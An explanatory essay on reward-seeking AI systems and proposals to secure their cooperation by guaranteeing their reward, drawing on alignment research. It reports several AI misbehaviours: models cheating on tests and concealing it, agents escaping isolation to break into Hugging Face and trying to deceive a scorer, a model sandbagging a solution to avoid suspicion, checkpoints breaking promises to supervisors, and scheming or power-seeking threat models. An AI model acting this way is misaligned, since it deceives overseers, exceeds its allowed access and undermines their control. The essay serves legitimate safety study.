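# Paying reward-seeking AIs to cooperate, and the cost of guaranteeing their reward

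## What is a reward-seeking AI, and what would it mean to pay one off?

A reward-seeking AI is a system that pursues a high score from its training process as an end in itself. Some AI safety researchers think such a system could arise as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a method in which developers score a model's behaviour and strengthen whatever scored well. This goal looks harmless. The reward is a number assigned by a program called the grader, and anyone with access to the grader can set that number to the highest value at almost no expense. One proposal is therefore for developers to give a reward-seeking AI the high score and ask it to cooperate in return.

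An AI may also care how certain its score is. People who give it a high score could lower it later, or lose control of the machines to somebody else. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, taking power from people may be the most reliable way to secure even something that is easy to provide. The essay describes its analysis as speculative. If it is right, an AI that wants very little could still have a reason to disempower everyone who might stop supplying it. The strength of that reason depends on what exactly the AI wants and for how long, and both depend on how training works.

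### One task, one score, one update

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better code. A training program gives the model the task of writing a function that sorts a list of dates. A grader then runs the model's function against twenty unit tests, each of which feeds it an input and compares the output with a stored answer. The grader assigns a 1 if all twenty tests pass and a 0 if any fails. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the steps leading to a 1 more likely and the steps leading to a 0 less likely. After enough rounds on enough tasks, the model writes code that passes tests.

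The score is the reward. The actions that share one reward make up an episode, which here covers everything the model does between reading the task and receiving its score. An episode need not match a conversation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the case of a model that goes back over its own work to look for mistakes: if the developer scores the review separately, the review is an episode of its own. Where rewards arrive at several points, the basic algorithms strengthen the action at time t in proportion to its return, a sum of the rewards from that point on in which later rewards count for less:

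Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount, a number no greater than 1. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, every action in the episode has the same return if we ignore the discount.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lists the steps between a model's behaviour and the update to its weights: something records what the model did, a person or a program evaluates the record and assigns a reward, a computer stores the number, and the training program uses it to change the weights. In ordinary training, doing well at one step goes with doing well at the others, but a bug can change that. Suppose the model could overwrite the number used in the update, while the tests still fail and the log still shows a 0. As Redwood Research points out, an AI that wanted that number to be high would overwrite it. An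 AI that wanted the tests to pass would have no reason to. A developer who hopes to pay an AI in reward has to know which of these it wants.

The difference between reward and quality of work is clearest when a model grades itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) formally describes this case of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the task. The model produces an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and its reward is g. An honest model whose answer merits 0.7 reports and receives 0.7. A model that reports 1 receives 1 even if y is nonsense, so it gets more reward than an honest model whenever the answer is imperfect. A pure reward-seeker would be just as satisfied if the developer set g to 1, whatever the quality of y.

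### What a model could learn from the score

The update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but as Carlsmith stresses, that doesn't settle what the trained model will want, if anything. Here "want" means only that the model makes and carries out plans towards some outcome. The date-sorting task could teach at least three different things.

The model may learn to do the task as the developer intended and try to write a function that sorts dates correctly. It may instead pick up a habit that happens to score well. For example, if the model can see the stored answers, copying them into the function scores a 1 without any sorting, and training will strengthen the copying. Redwood Research calls such rote patterns reward hacking and distinguishes them from reward-seeking, because the model need not be planning around the score. Or the model may come to pursue the score itself. It then works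 out what the grader checks and does whatever is most likely to pass, whether that is sorting the dates or copying the answers. Carlsmith compares this to engineers at a widget factory, one of whom tries to make good widgets while another tries to get good performance reviews.

As long as the reviews are accurate, the two engineers produce much the same widgets. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI, therefore defines reward-seeking by how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. If a reward-seeker is convinced that the unit tests no longer determine its reward, it will move its effort to whatever does. A model that does the task as intended will go on sorting dates, and a model with a copying habit will presumably go on copying.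 On this definition, reward-seeking comes in degrees and varies with the setting. A model might act on its beliefs about the grader in coding tasks and ignore them in ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues report signs of reward-seeking in current models.

Training might make a model want reward because "get a high score" is a simple goal that helps in every training task. A model with a different goal, such as curiosity, loses reward whenever developers set a task on which following that goal scores badly. But a model that does the task as intended also earns full marks while the grader is right, so this argument alone doesn't show that training favours the reward-seeker over the well-behaved model. The two score differently when the grader is wrong. If one of the twenty stored answers is wrong, a model that sorts every list correctly gets a 0, while a model that finds and matches the wrong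 answer gets a 1, and training reinforces the matching. How often reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers probably depends a good deal on how often graders are wrong in ways a model can discover.

### Reward-seekers, fitness-seekers and schemers

The faulty test also helps distinguish the kinds of AI a developer might face. The developer wants the model to sort the dates correctly and report the mistake in the test. A reward-seeker writes a function that handles nineteen cases correctly, adds a special rule to match the wrong answer in the twentieth, and reports the mistake only if it expects to be rewarded for doing so.

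Reward-seekers are one type of what Alex Mallen calls fitness-seekers, which are AIs that want reward, reinforcement, deployment or something else closely correlated with being selected by training. Not all fitness-seekers would cheat here. One that wants developers to choose it for deployment, and believes they discard models that rig their answers to tests, will write the correct function and accept the 0.

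An outside-world goal is a goal about the world beyond the AI's training signal, such as the number of paperclips or the welfare of people. A model that cared whether people's appointments came out in the right order would write the correct function and complain about the test, regardless of its score. Such goals can also be small. The forum discussion *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* raises the idea of an AI that wants a tungsten cube to stand on a particular desk.

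A schemer performs well in training to gain long-term power, which it wants for some further goal, often one about the outside world. On the coding task it would match the wrong answer just as the reward-seeker does, but it would do so because a low score might cause training to alter its goals or developers to give it less responsibility. In Carlsmith's factory, the schemer is like an employee who wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually a nicer house.

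Højmark and colleagues count both employees as reward-seekers, since under oversight both do what they believe the grader rewards. This grouping is sensible enough for measuring behaviour, but the difference between the two matters for payment. A guaranteed score of 1 gives an AI that wants reward for its own sake what it wants, but it gives a schemer only good standing with its developers, which the schemer will stop needing once it has enough power to do without them.

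An AI that wants to maximise its reward over all time can be both a reward-seeker and a schemer. Carlsmith restricts his own class of reward-seekers to AIs that care about reward on the present episode, so he excludes this one. Even though it wants reward, he counts it as a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later.

### Delivering reward and guaranteeing it

Paying an AI off means giving it what it wants in return for not subverting its developers. The AI would not disable their monitoring, hide flaws in its work or help someone else take control. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a version in which developers give the AI nearly everything they can cheaply grant, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this to feeding people. Almost anyone will steal if they have no other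 way to eat, but people who get hungry can still be good neighbours when they have food.

In training, the model gets a reward of 1 by passing the tests. Under the exchange, it gets close to the maximum reward even when some tests fail, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, but loses the reward if developers catch it tampering with the grader. Since most of the reward now depends on good conduct, the model's motivation to write good code has to come mostly from the bonus or from whatever else it wants.

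The exchange suits only wants that are "cheaply satisfied", which means they meet two conditions. People must be able to meet the want by giving up very little, and the AI must then be unwilling to take a substantial risk to get more. Redwood Research imagines an AI that would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. An AI that wants its own weights to do the most important work inside an AI company fails the first condition, because developers could satisfy it only by giving it a great deal of influence.

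The imagined AI in that example already has a guarantee. A real one would start with only a payment and some expectation of more, and guaranteeing those payments could cost far more than making them. Delivering reward means writing a number and perhaps running an update with it, so even a very long series of payments is cheap. Guaranteeing reward means ruling out anything that could end the payments, such as a change of mind at the company, a bankruptcy, a hostile government, a rival AI or a fire in the data centre. Even small risks add up. If the payments have a 99% chance of continuing through any given year, they have about a 90% chance of lasting ten years and about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred.

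The tungsten cube has the same structure, although it has nothing to do with training. The proposal gives the AI's goal as

U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) · 1[cube on desk at time t] dt

where t is time in years and the bracketed term equals 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. The discount halves the weight of each moment every three years, so the first three years carry half of the total value and all later time carries the other half. Someone could put the cube on the desk this afternoon. Half of what the AI cares about would still depend on who has the desk after year three, and on whether they leave the cube alone.

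An AI that cares only about the present episode has much less need of a guarantee, since developers can give it everything it wants before the episode ends. The payment still has to be dependable, though. Carlsmith thinks such an AI would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if that would bring it more reward on the episode. For an AI that cares about reward indefinitely, today's reward of 1 matters very little compared with all the payments still to come.

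The AI wants its reward guaranteed, but developers want to remain able to correct the AI, retrain it or switch it off, and the access that lets them do those things also lets them withhold the reward. A guarantee that held even if the developers changed their minds would have to remove that access. While they have it, they can only promise the reward, and the value of that promise to the AI depends on how likely it thinks they are to keep their word (its credence).

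## Do current AI systems seek reward, and does granting it change what they do?

A promise of reward can only influence an AI that cares about reward. Current models often cheat to score well, and some reason openly about how a grader will judge them, but neither fact shows that they want the score. A model might also cheat out of a habit it learned in training, or because it misunderstood what the task allows. Guaranteeing the score removes the reason to cheat for a model that wants the score, but it doesn't change a habit or correct a misunderstanding.

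### How much models cheat

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved on a set of software tasks. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same standard tools.

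The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was above 270 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

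METR did not set out to test motive, and these results provide little evidence about it. METR believes that prompts and a task's exact wording affect how often a model cheats, so some cases may have been misunderstandings. But it also noted that Sol concealed misbehaviour, which a model that had simply misread the rules would have had no reason to do. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks.

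The benchmark ImpossibleBench leaves less room for misunderstanding than some tests do. It gives coding models unit tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them all only by breaking a rule. A pass could still come from seeking the score or from a habit of making tests pass. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a paper that applies criminology to AI cheating, describes the benchmark and notes that the field has no theory of when and why models cheat.

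### Turner's argument that reward need not become a goal

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a model can learn to earn reward without wanting it. His argument starts from what reward does in the training algorithm. In the simplest methods, each update to the model's weights θ has the form

Δθ = α · G · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

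Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, α sets the size of the step, and G is the return. Reward enters the formula only through G, a multiplier that controls how strongly training reinforces whatever processing led to the action. The model doesn't need to observe the reward.

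Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While doing this, the AI is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the button press strengthens that processing. If the AI later discovers the button and could press it itself, it has no particular reason to want it pressed, because training has never reinforced any thought about the button. On this account, an AI comes to want reward only if thoughts about reward have already helped to produce actions that training then reinforced. Turner was objecting to the assumption that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seekers, but he did not claim that it never could.

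Turner's argument explains how a model could come to copy stored answers purely out of habit. But unlike Turner's rubbish collector, a language model has read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about the grader from the first episode. If those thoughts lead to higher scores, the update strengthens them along with everything else that contributed. Turner's mechanism would then push the model towards reward-seeking.

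Højmark and colleagues review signs of reward-seeking in several system cards from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, the internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score.

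Højmark and colleagues treat the findings on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as evidence of awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model could know exactly how its work is graded without mainly pursuing a high grade.

A case from Anthropic's Claude Mythos card is harder to explain as awareness alone. A model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model seems to have planned to score well without getting caught, though it could have wanted the good result for some further purpose.

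### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models seek reward by changing what the models believed about their grader. They took checkpoints, snapshots saved partway through training, from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability without safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

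The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

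gap = R(grader favours f, leadership opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, leadership favours f)

where R is how often the model does f, here breaking the promise to finish the task. The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier checkpoint to 78 in the later one.

Each set of documents has to give the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because in preliminary experiments, models that learned only one authority's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. If the documents gave only the grader's preference, a model that followed it might have been trying to please its developers.

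The researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They then tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its average gap on a neutral choice of coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The same comparison on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change, consistent with Redwood Research's view that the training had taken hold less firmly in that model.

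Practice at exploiting tests can make a model more responsive to graders in general, even on matters of style unrelated to cheating. It can also lead to more harmful cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that were trained on fairly harmless exploits and then exploited tasks where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. These models had learned something broader than a single trick, but it could have been a general readiness to cheat rather than a desire for reward.

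The o3 result is the best evidence so far that a model's behaviour can depend on what it thinks will earn reward. It comes from coding tasks and from checkpoints that had not yet had safety training, so it may not describe the models people use. Some models also recognised this kind of evaluation as a test and chose whatever they thought the evaluators wanted to see. A schemer would produce the same gap, which is a more basic limitation for anyone hoping to pay an AI. The late checkpoint followed the grader, but the experiment does not show whether it would have been content with a high score.

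### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of cheating came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through long tasks) on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the records on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

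The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

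Misunderstanding played a part, but the agents did not misread the rules. Their instructions told them to use one specified weakness in a target program, and agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so an honest agent given one of these could only have reported failure.

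The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, and the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks.

We would expect a reward-seeker to take an interest in the scorer, but that interest also has a simpler explanation. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that influencing the evaluator became useful for that. An agent that treats a passing result as proof of completion will study the scorer even if it doesn't care about the score itself.

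Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with seeking their own reward. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could inform others but not benefit themselves. Agents that expected to fail anyway did this more readily. One with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, then agreed after deciding that it already had almost no chance of success. Another had proposed a way to learn about the scorer but abandoned its own attempt because it judged the risk to its result too high. Abandoning the attempt looks more like reward-seeking than agreeing to end the run, though an agent determined to finish its task might have made the same choice.

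The agents may have learned to cooperate during training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some circumstances. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted independent investigators to pursue questions including this one and the motives behind such incidents.

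If OpenAI had convinced these agents that they would receive a passing score whatever they submitted, any that wanted the score would have had no further reason to investigate the scorer. Agents that wanted a working solution, or wanted to help the others, could have carried on as before. This experiment would have helped to separate the motives, but the investigators did not run it and had no access to the internal model that most of the agents ran on.

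### Offering Claude a payment

Mallen's satiation essay for Redwood Research reports two conversations in which he asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly what it wanted. He gave the model a draft of the essay so that it knew why he was asking. He then asked it about the role of the Stamp Act in the American Revolution and had it choose between two payments. Option (a) was a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer. Option (b) was a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, such as praise or up to $50 of spending. The choice imitates the one facing a paid AI, which can accept a guaranteed reward or gamble on getting more through subversion.

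Mallen acknowledges that he made a mistake in the first conversation by capping spending in (b) at $50, which guaranteed that (a) would be no worse. In that conversation, Claude said that it had no persistent desire for reward, money, praise or continued existence, but it picked (a) and named the Against Malaria Foundation. (Mallen writes that he gave the $55 to GiveDirectly instead.) He raised the cap to $60 for the second conversation, in which Claude refused both options and said that naming a charity would only be imitating what a helpful AI would say. Claude answered the history question both times.

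Mallen is unsure how far to take these replies at face value. A summary of Claude's reasoning in the second conversation includes a denial that it was a reward-seeker, which he thinks suggests that the model thought such a desire would be unwelcome. A model that had learned to deny having wants would probably give similar answers whether or not it had them.

Even if Claude answered frankly, we would learn little about whether payment reduces misconduct. Mallen was using the ordinary chat interface and could not offer a reward in training, and the history question gave Claude no obvious opportunity to cheat. Two replies, one of them to a faulty offer, are too few to show how the model usually responds.

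### Building a motive that developers can satisfy

Payment may do little for today's models if most of their cheating is reflexive. Anders Cairns Woodruff and Mallen raise this problem in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. They propose that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers teach the model to want a high score on its current task. If flawed tests then reward cheating, training should strengthen this limited motive instead of something worse, such as a desire for long-term power, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Once the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, so its behavior should then depend on its better motives.

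The "score" in this proposal is a rule that the developer sets, not a number stored on a particular machine. Woodruff and Mallen compare a model that cares about this score to a student who takes pride in having met the standard even if the teacher writes down the wrong mark. Such a model would have no stored number to seize. A developer could satisfy it with a statement, provided that the model believed the statement, cared only about the present episode, and kept the same motives during deployment.

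Woodruff and Mallen observe that current models sometimes explain their cheating as what the user wanted. Payment alone cannot fix this kind of misunderstanding, but a unified motive might help. A model that could recognise its own wish for a score would need such explanations less, and might stop cheating once it had the score.

The proposal depends on the model still having good motives once its desire for a high score is satisfied. Woodruff and Mallen worry that score-seeking could displace those motives, because a model that wants only a high score can give well-behaved answers in safety training without acquiring any other values. A satisfied model might also put in less effort if it had learned its skills in order to score well. And a model with one coherent goal may be better at scheming than one with several unrelated bad habits.

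The same team tested the idea in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on invented documents about an assistant called PRISM-4, which has a mild desire for a score of 1. They added a "warm-start" of 200 coding problems in which PRISM-4 has not been promised its score and decides to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one faulty test. Correct programs failed that test and earned nothing, but the model could earn full reward by cheating. Throughout this stage, the researchers told the model in the prompt that its desire for a score was unsatisfied. They then gave it new problems and told it that the desire was satisfied.

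The model cheated on about 10% of the new problems. Without the warm-start it cheated on about 100%, so the promise of a score alone had no visible effect. The team also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks the model to cheat so that it associates cheating with the request. The best general prompt left cheating at about 50%. A prompt that named the specific form of cheating reduced it to about 0%, but developers who know what to name could probably detect and penalise that cheating anyway. The comparison also gives the spillway method an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparatory training.

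A reward-seeker that stops cheating once it has its reward is only one possible explanation for a drop to 10%. After the warm-start and before any reinforcement learning, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when told it was unsatisfied and almost never when told it was satisfied. Reinforcement learning then had less cheating to add under the unsatisfied prompt, so less of it may have spread to the satisfied prompt. The researchers found this pattern in many of their runs, with some exceptions.

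Commenters on the forum LessWrong suggested that the model in *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* may simply have learned to cheat under one prompt and not carried the habit over to a different one. They proposed testing this by keeping the training prompt and changing only a few words, such as "unsatiated" to "satiated". If cheating still fell sharply, the overall wording of the prompt could not explain the drop.

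The team's results give some support to the idea that the model had learned a habit. On simple problems with correct tests, the unsatisfied model still cheated, although an honest solution would have earned the full score. The team had wanted the model to be motivated to cheat only when honest work fails, and they conclude that it did not properly learn this motive. They attribute this to the warm-start, which showed an unsatisfied assistant cheating every time. The experiment also could not show whether satisfied models do less useful work, because every training problem contained a fault and the model therefore learned nothing worth preserving from training.

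As of October 2026, this appears to be the only published experiment that grants a model its score and measures whether it then cheats less. The researchers had deliberately made the model seek reward. When they put an ordinary Llama with a default prompt through the same environment, it did not start to cheat. No comparable test seems to exist for a model that came to seek reward during normal training.

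The o3 experiment is some indirect evidence that payment could work. The late checkpoint broke its promise far less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so making reward depend on good conduct can change what such a model does. But the experiment changed which behaviour earned the reward, and did not test whether a model that already had the reward would stop trying to get more. Højmark and colleagues also instilled the belief by fine-tuning, partly because they expected the model to doubt their invented claims if it read them in a prompt. A model may also doubt an honest developer who offers reward in a prompt.

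## How would developers grant the reward, and what would it cost?

If the model believes the offer, what developers must provide depends on which part of training the model cares about. It ranges from almost nothing to control over a company's most important work.

### The price of each kind of reward

Of the things an AI could want, a high score from a grader is the cheapest for developers to grant. They can add a line of code that returns a score of 1 whatever the model submits, without changing the model's weights.

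An AI might instead want the training program to act on the score by computing a weight update with a reward of 1. Developers can do this on a copy of the model and then delete the copy, so it doesn't matter if the update makes the copy useless. In his satiation essay for Redwood Research, Mallen treats this as relatively cheap, though he estimates that computing an update for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model. A company serving millions of users would notice that increase. It matters less in AI research, where a model may spend much of its time waiting for a large experiment to finish or a person to reply.

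Granting the reward does developers much more harm if the AI cares whether people go on to use the updated weights. Developers then have to apply the update to the deployed model, and each reward makes the model more likely to repeat its latest answer, however bad it was. Developers would also lose their main way to correct the model, because they cannot discourage an answer while giving it the maximum reward.

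Developers could not reinforce everything even if they were willing to. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Some training methods have the model attempt a task several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt receives a reward of 1, none is above average and the model's weights do not change. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, also for Redwood Research, describes an AI that wants its reward to be high compared with that of the other attempts. Such an AI could gain by sabotaging the other attempts, and developers could not satisfy every attempt at once.

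The most demanding AI on this scale wants to do a company's most important work, such as designing the next AI. Developers would have to keep it in that role even after they had built a safer or more capable system. Woodruff and Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, call this kind of influence "very costly" to grant. Developers might be able to grant a more modest role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, and an AI content with that role might reveal its motives in exchange for it. But if developers keep removing the AIs that reveal such motives, they risk ending up with ones that want the most safety-critical jobs.

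Mallen also considers a "retirement package", which would let the AI do as it likes with its own weights in an isolated data centre. The company would still need another AI to do the work, and that AI might not accept the same package.

### Does the reward have a maximum?

Developers can easily grant a score of 1 partly because it is the highest score possible. If an AI wants the largest possible number and the scale has no upper limit, developers cannot fully satisfy it. They might write a reward of one million, but an AI in control of the machines could write one billion. If it values every extra unit equally, a 1% chance of getting the billion is worth ten million to it, or ten times the developers' reward. Raising the reward doesn't help, because whoever controls the machines can always write a larger number or add memory to hold one.

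An AI that always prefers a larger number can still be cheap to satisfy if each increase matters less than the last. Suppose it values a reward r according to the function

u(r) = r / (1 + r)

This value rises with the reward and approaches 1. A reward of 99 is worth 0.99, and even an infinite reward would be worth only 1. An AI guaranteed a reward of 99, which developers can write as easily as a reward of 1, would therefore refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with nothing.

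Training may favour a preference of this kind. Many training programs limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, and beyond that limit a higher reward brings no extra reinforcement. Redwood Research points out that a model that took large risks for enormous rewards would then lose influence to one that did not. But the same limit might instead favour AIs that seek influence directly, which are much more expensive to pay. And if every reward in training is a 0 or a 1, developers can't learn from training whether the model would prefer a 2.

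An AI with a bounded desire for reward may also want other things without limit. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, compares this to a person who needs only so much oxygen but also wants to improve the world, and so keeps finding more to do. An AI with many satiable preferences would likewise be insatiable if it had one preference without limit. Paying its reward would not make such an AI content, but it would still give the AI something to lose. Whether the AI cooperates would then depend largely on how strong the unlimited want is compared with the desire for reward.

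### Finding the payment

Developers do not need to know the function u in advance. Redwood Research describes a procedure in which developers find the right payment by giving the AI a series of choices.

Developers begin with a task like those the AI will do in deployment, such as sorting dates. They then decide what the AI will receive if they catch it undermining their control. Mallen recommends a neutral outcome, such as no payment or the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training (say, 0.6). He advises against the worst available outcome because he does not want developers to threaten the AI.

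The next choice is the satiation fraction q, which sets how close the payment comes to satisfying every want of the AI's that developers can cheaply meet. With q at 0.99, developers offer the AI a choice between a certain payment S and a gamble with a 99% chance of whichever of those things it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. It is free to do the task in either case. Developers have to specify exactly what they can give, let the AI name its favourite again each time, and actually deliver the reward.

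Suppose the AI names a reward of 1. When developers offer an S of 0.9 it takes the gamble, and when they offer 0.999 it takes the certain payment. They narrow the range until it has no clear preference. For an AI that values reward in proportion to its size, this happens at

S = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996

A more cautious AI would accept slightly less. If it valued a reward by its square root, for example, S would be about 0.9955.

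In deployment, developers pay the AI 0.996 for each task of this kind, as long as they do not catch it undermining them. They can add a bonus of up to 0.004 for good work. (If they include the bonus in the choices they offer, the AI will accept a slightly lower S.) Without a bonus, successful subversion could gain the AI at most 0.004, whereas getting caught would cost it 0.396, or 99 times as much. If M is the best cheap outcome and N is the neutral one, then

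(S − N) / (M − S) = q / (1 − q)

The ratio depends only on q, so a harsher outcome for misconduct would lower the payment the AI accepts without changing the ratio. With N at 0, S falls to 0.99, and the AI stands to lose 0.99 or gain 0.01. This supports Mallen's preference for a neutral outcome, at least for an AI that chooses consistently.

Changing q does matter. If q were 0.9 and the neutral outcome were again 0.6, the payment would be 0.96. Developers would have ten times as much room for a bonus, but the AI would lose only nine times as much from getting caught as it could gain from subversion.

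The AI may require different rewards for chat and coding, or for different kinds of coding, so developers repeat the test on a variety of tasks. Once they can predict S from the type of task, they only need to check it occasionally.

Some AIs might keep choosing the gamble however high S went. Mallen would pay these AIs with a lottery. An AI that cooperated would have a probability of 0.99 + 0.01 × (task score) of receiving the maximum payment, so work that scored 0.5 would give it a 99.5% chance. An AI that developers caught subverting them would have no chance. He prefers fixed payments where they work, partly because that is how we usually pay people. The lottery still needs a maximum payment, so it does not solve the problem of an AI for which no number is large enough.

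The procedure assumes that an AI treats a lottery with stated odds the same way it treats a real risk. Mallen doubts this. Current models often attempt problems they can't reliably complete in one go, which may be a sign of overconfidence. A model could turn down a gamble with known odds and still overestimate its chance of getting past a monitor.

### Will a paid AI still work hard?

With 0.996 guaranteed, the AI has only 0.004 left to earn by writing good code. In theory, a pure reward-seeker would work as hard for that as it did for the full 1, because it has nothing else to gain. Commenters on Mallen's draft disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some could not see why guaranteeing the reward would make the AI less useful, while others were nearly certain that it would and that the proposal would fail as a result.

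Mallen thinks some loss is fairly likely by default. Training may have balanced the model's desire for reward against a drive to be efficient, and satisfying the desire for reward would upset that balance. For example, a model whose code has just failed the tests for the tenth time may keep trying because it wants the reward. Once most of the reward is certain, it may stop early instead.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* provides some evidence about what makes current models try harder. Urging the models to make an effort improved their output on all four tasks, and calling them "world-class" improved their essays and grant abstracts. The researchers also offered incentives based on the models' stated preferences. One of them said in a discussion of the results that an incentive the models rated highly did not raise performance above the baseline, although the effort and role prompts easily did. If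 reward works the same way, guaranteeing it would not reduce a model's effort much, but offering a bonus would not increase it much either. However, an outcome described in a prompt may be a poor stand-in for reward, especially for a model that learned in training to seek reward.

Developers can measure any loss of effort before they deploy a paid AI widely. Mallen thinks a little training might then remove it, since the model already has the skills. Developers could train the paid model to copy the answers it gives without a deal, but this might teach it to ignore the deal. He thinks reinforcement learning with the deal in place is safer, perhaps with the unpaid model helping to assign the rewards.

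He also suggests that the loss may be worst where payment matters least, because an AI that stops trying when only a small bonus is left may not pursue reward single-mindedly enough to seize power for it. This is less convincing, since an AI could ignore a bonus of 0.004 and still go to great lengths to protect the other 0.996, just as an employee who turns down overtime might fight hard against being fired.

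The extra training could also make the AI harder to satisfy. Mallen calls this "hedonic adaptation", psychologists' term for people getting used to good fortune. Training may have to make the AI care a great deal about a bonus before it will work hard for it. If the AI came to care as much about the top 0.004 as about the 0.396 below it, it would have as much to gain from subversion as to lose, even though the payments had not changed. Developers could repeat the choice test and adjust the payment, which would help if the AI now wanted some other cheap thing. If no cheap payment satisfied it, they would have to choose between making the AI work hard and keeping it safe.

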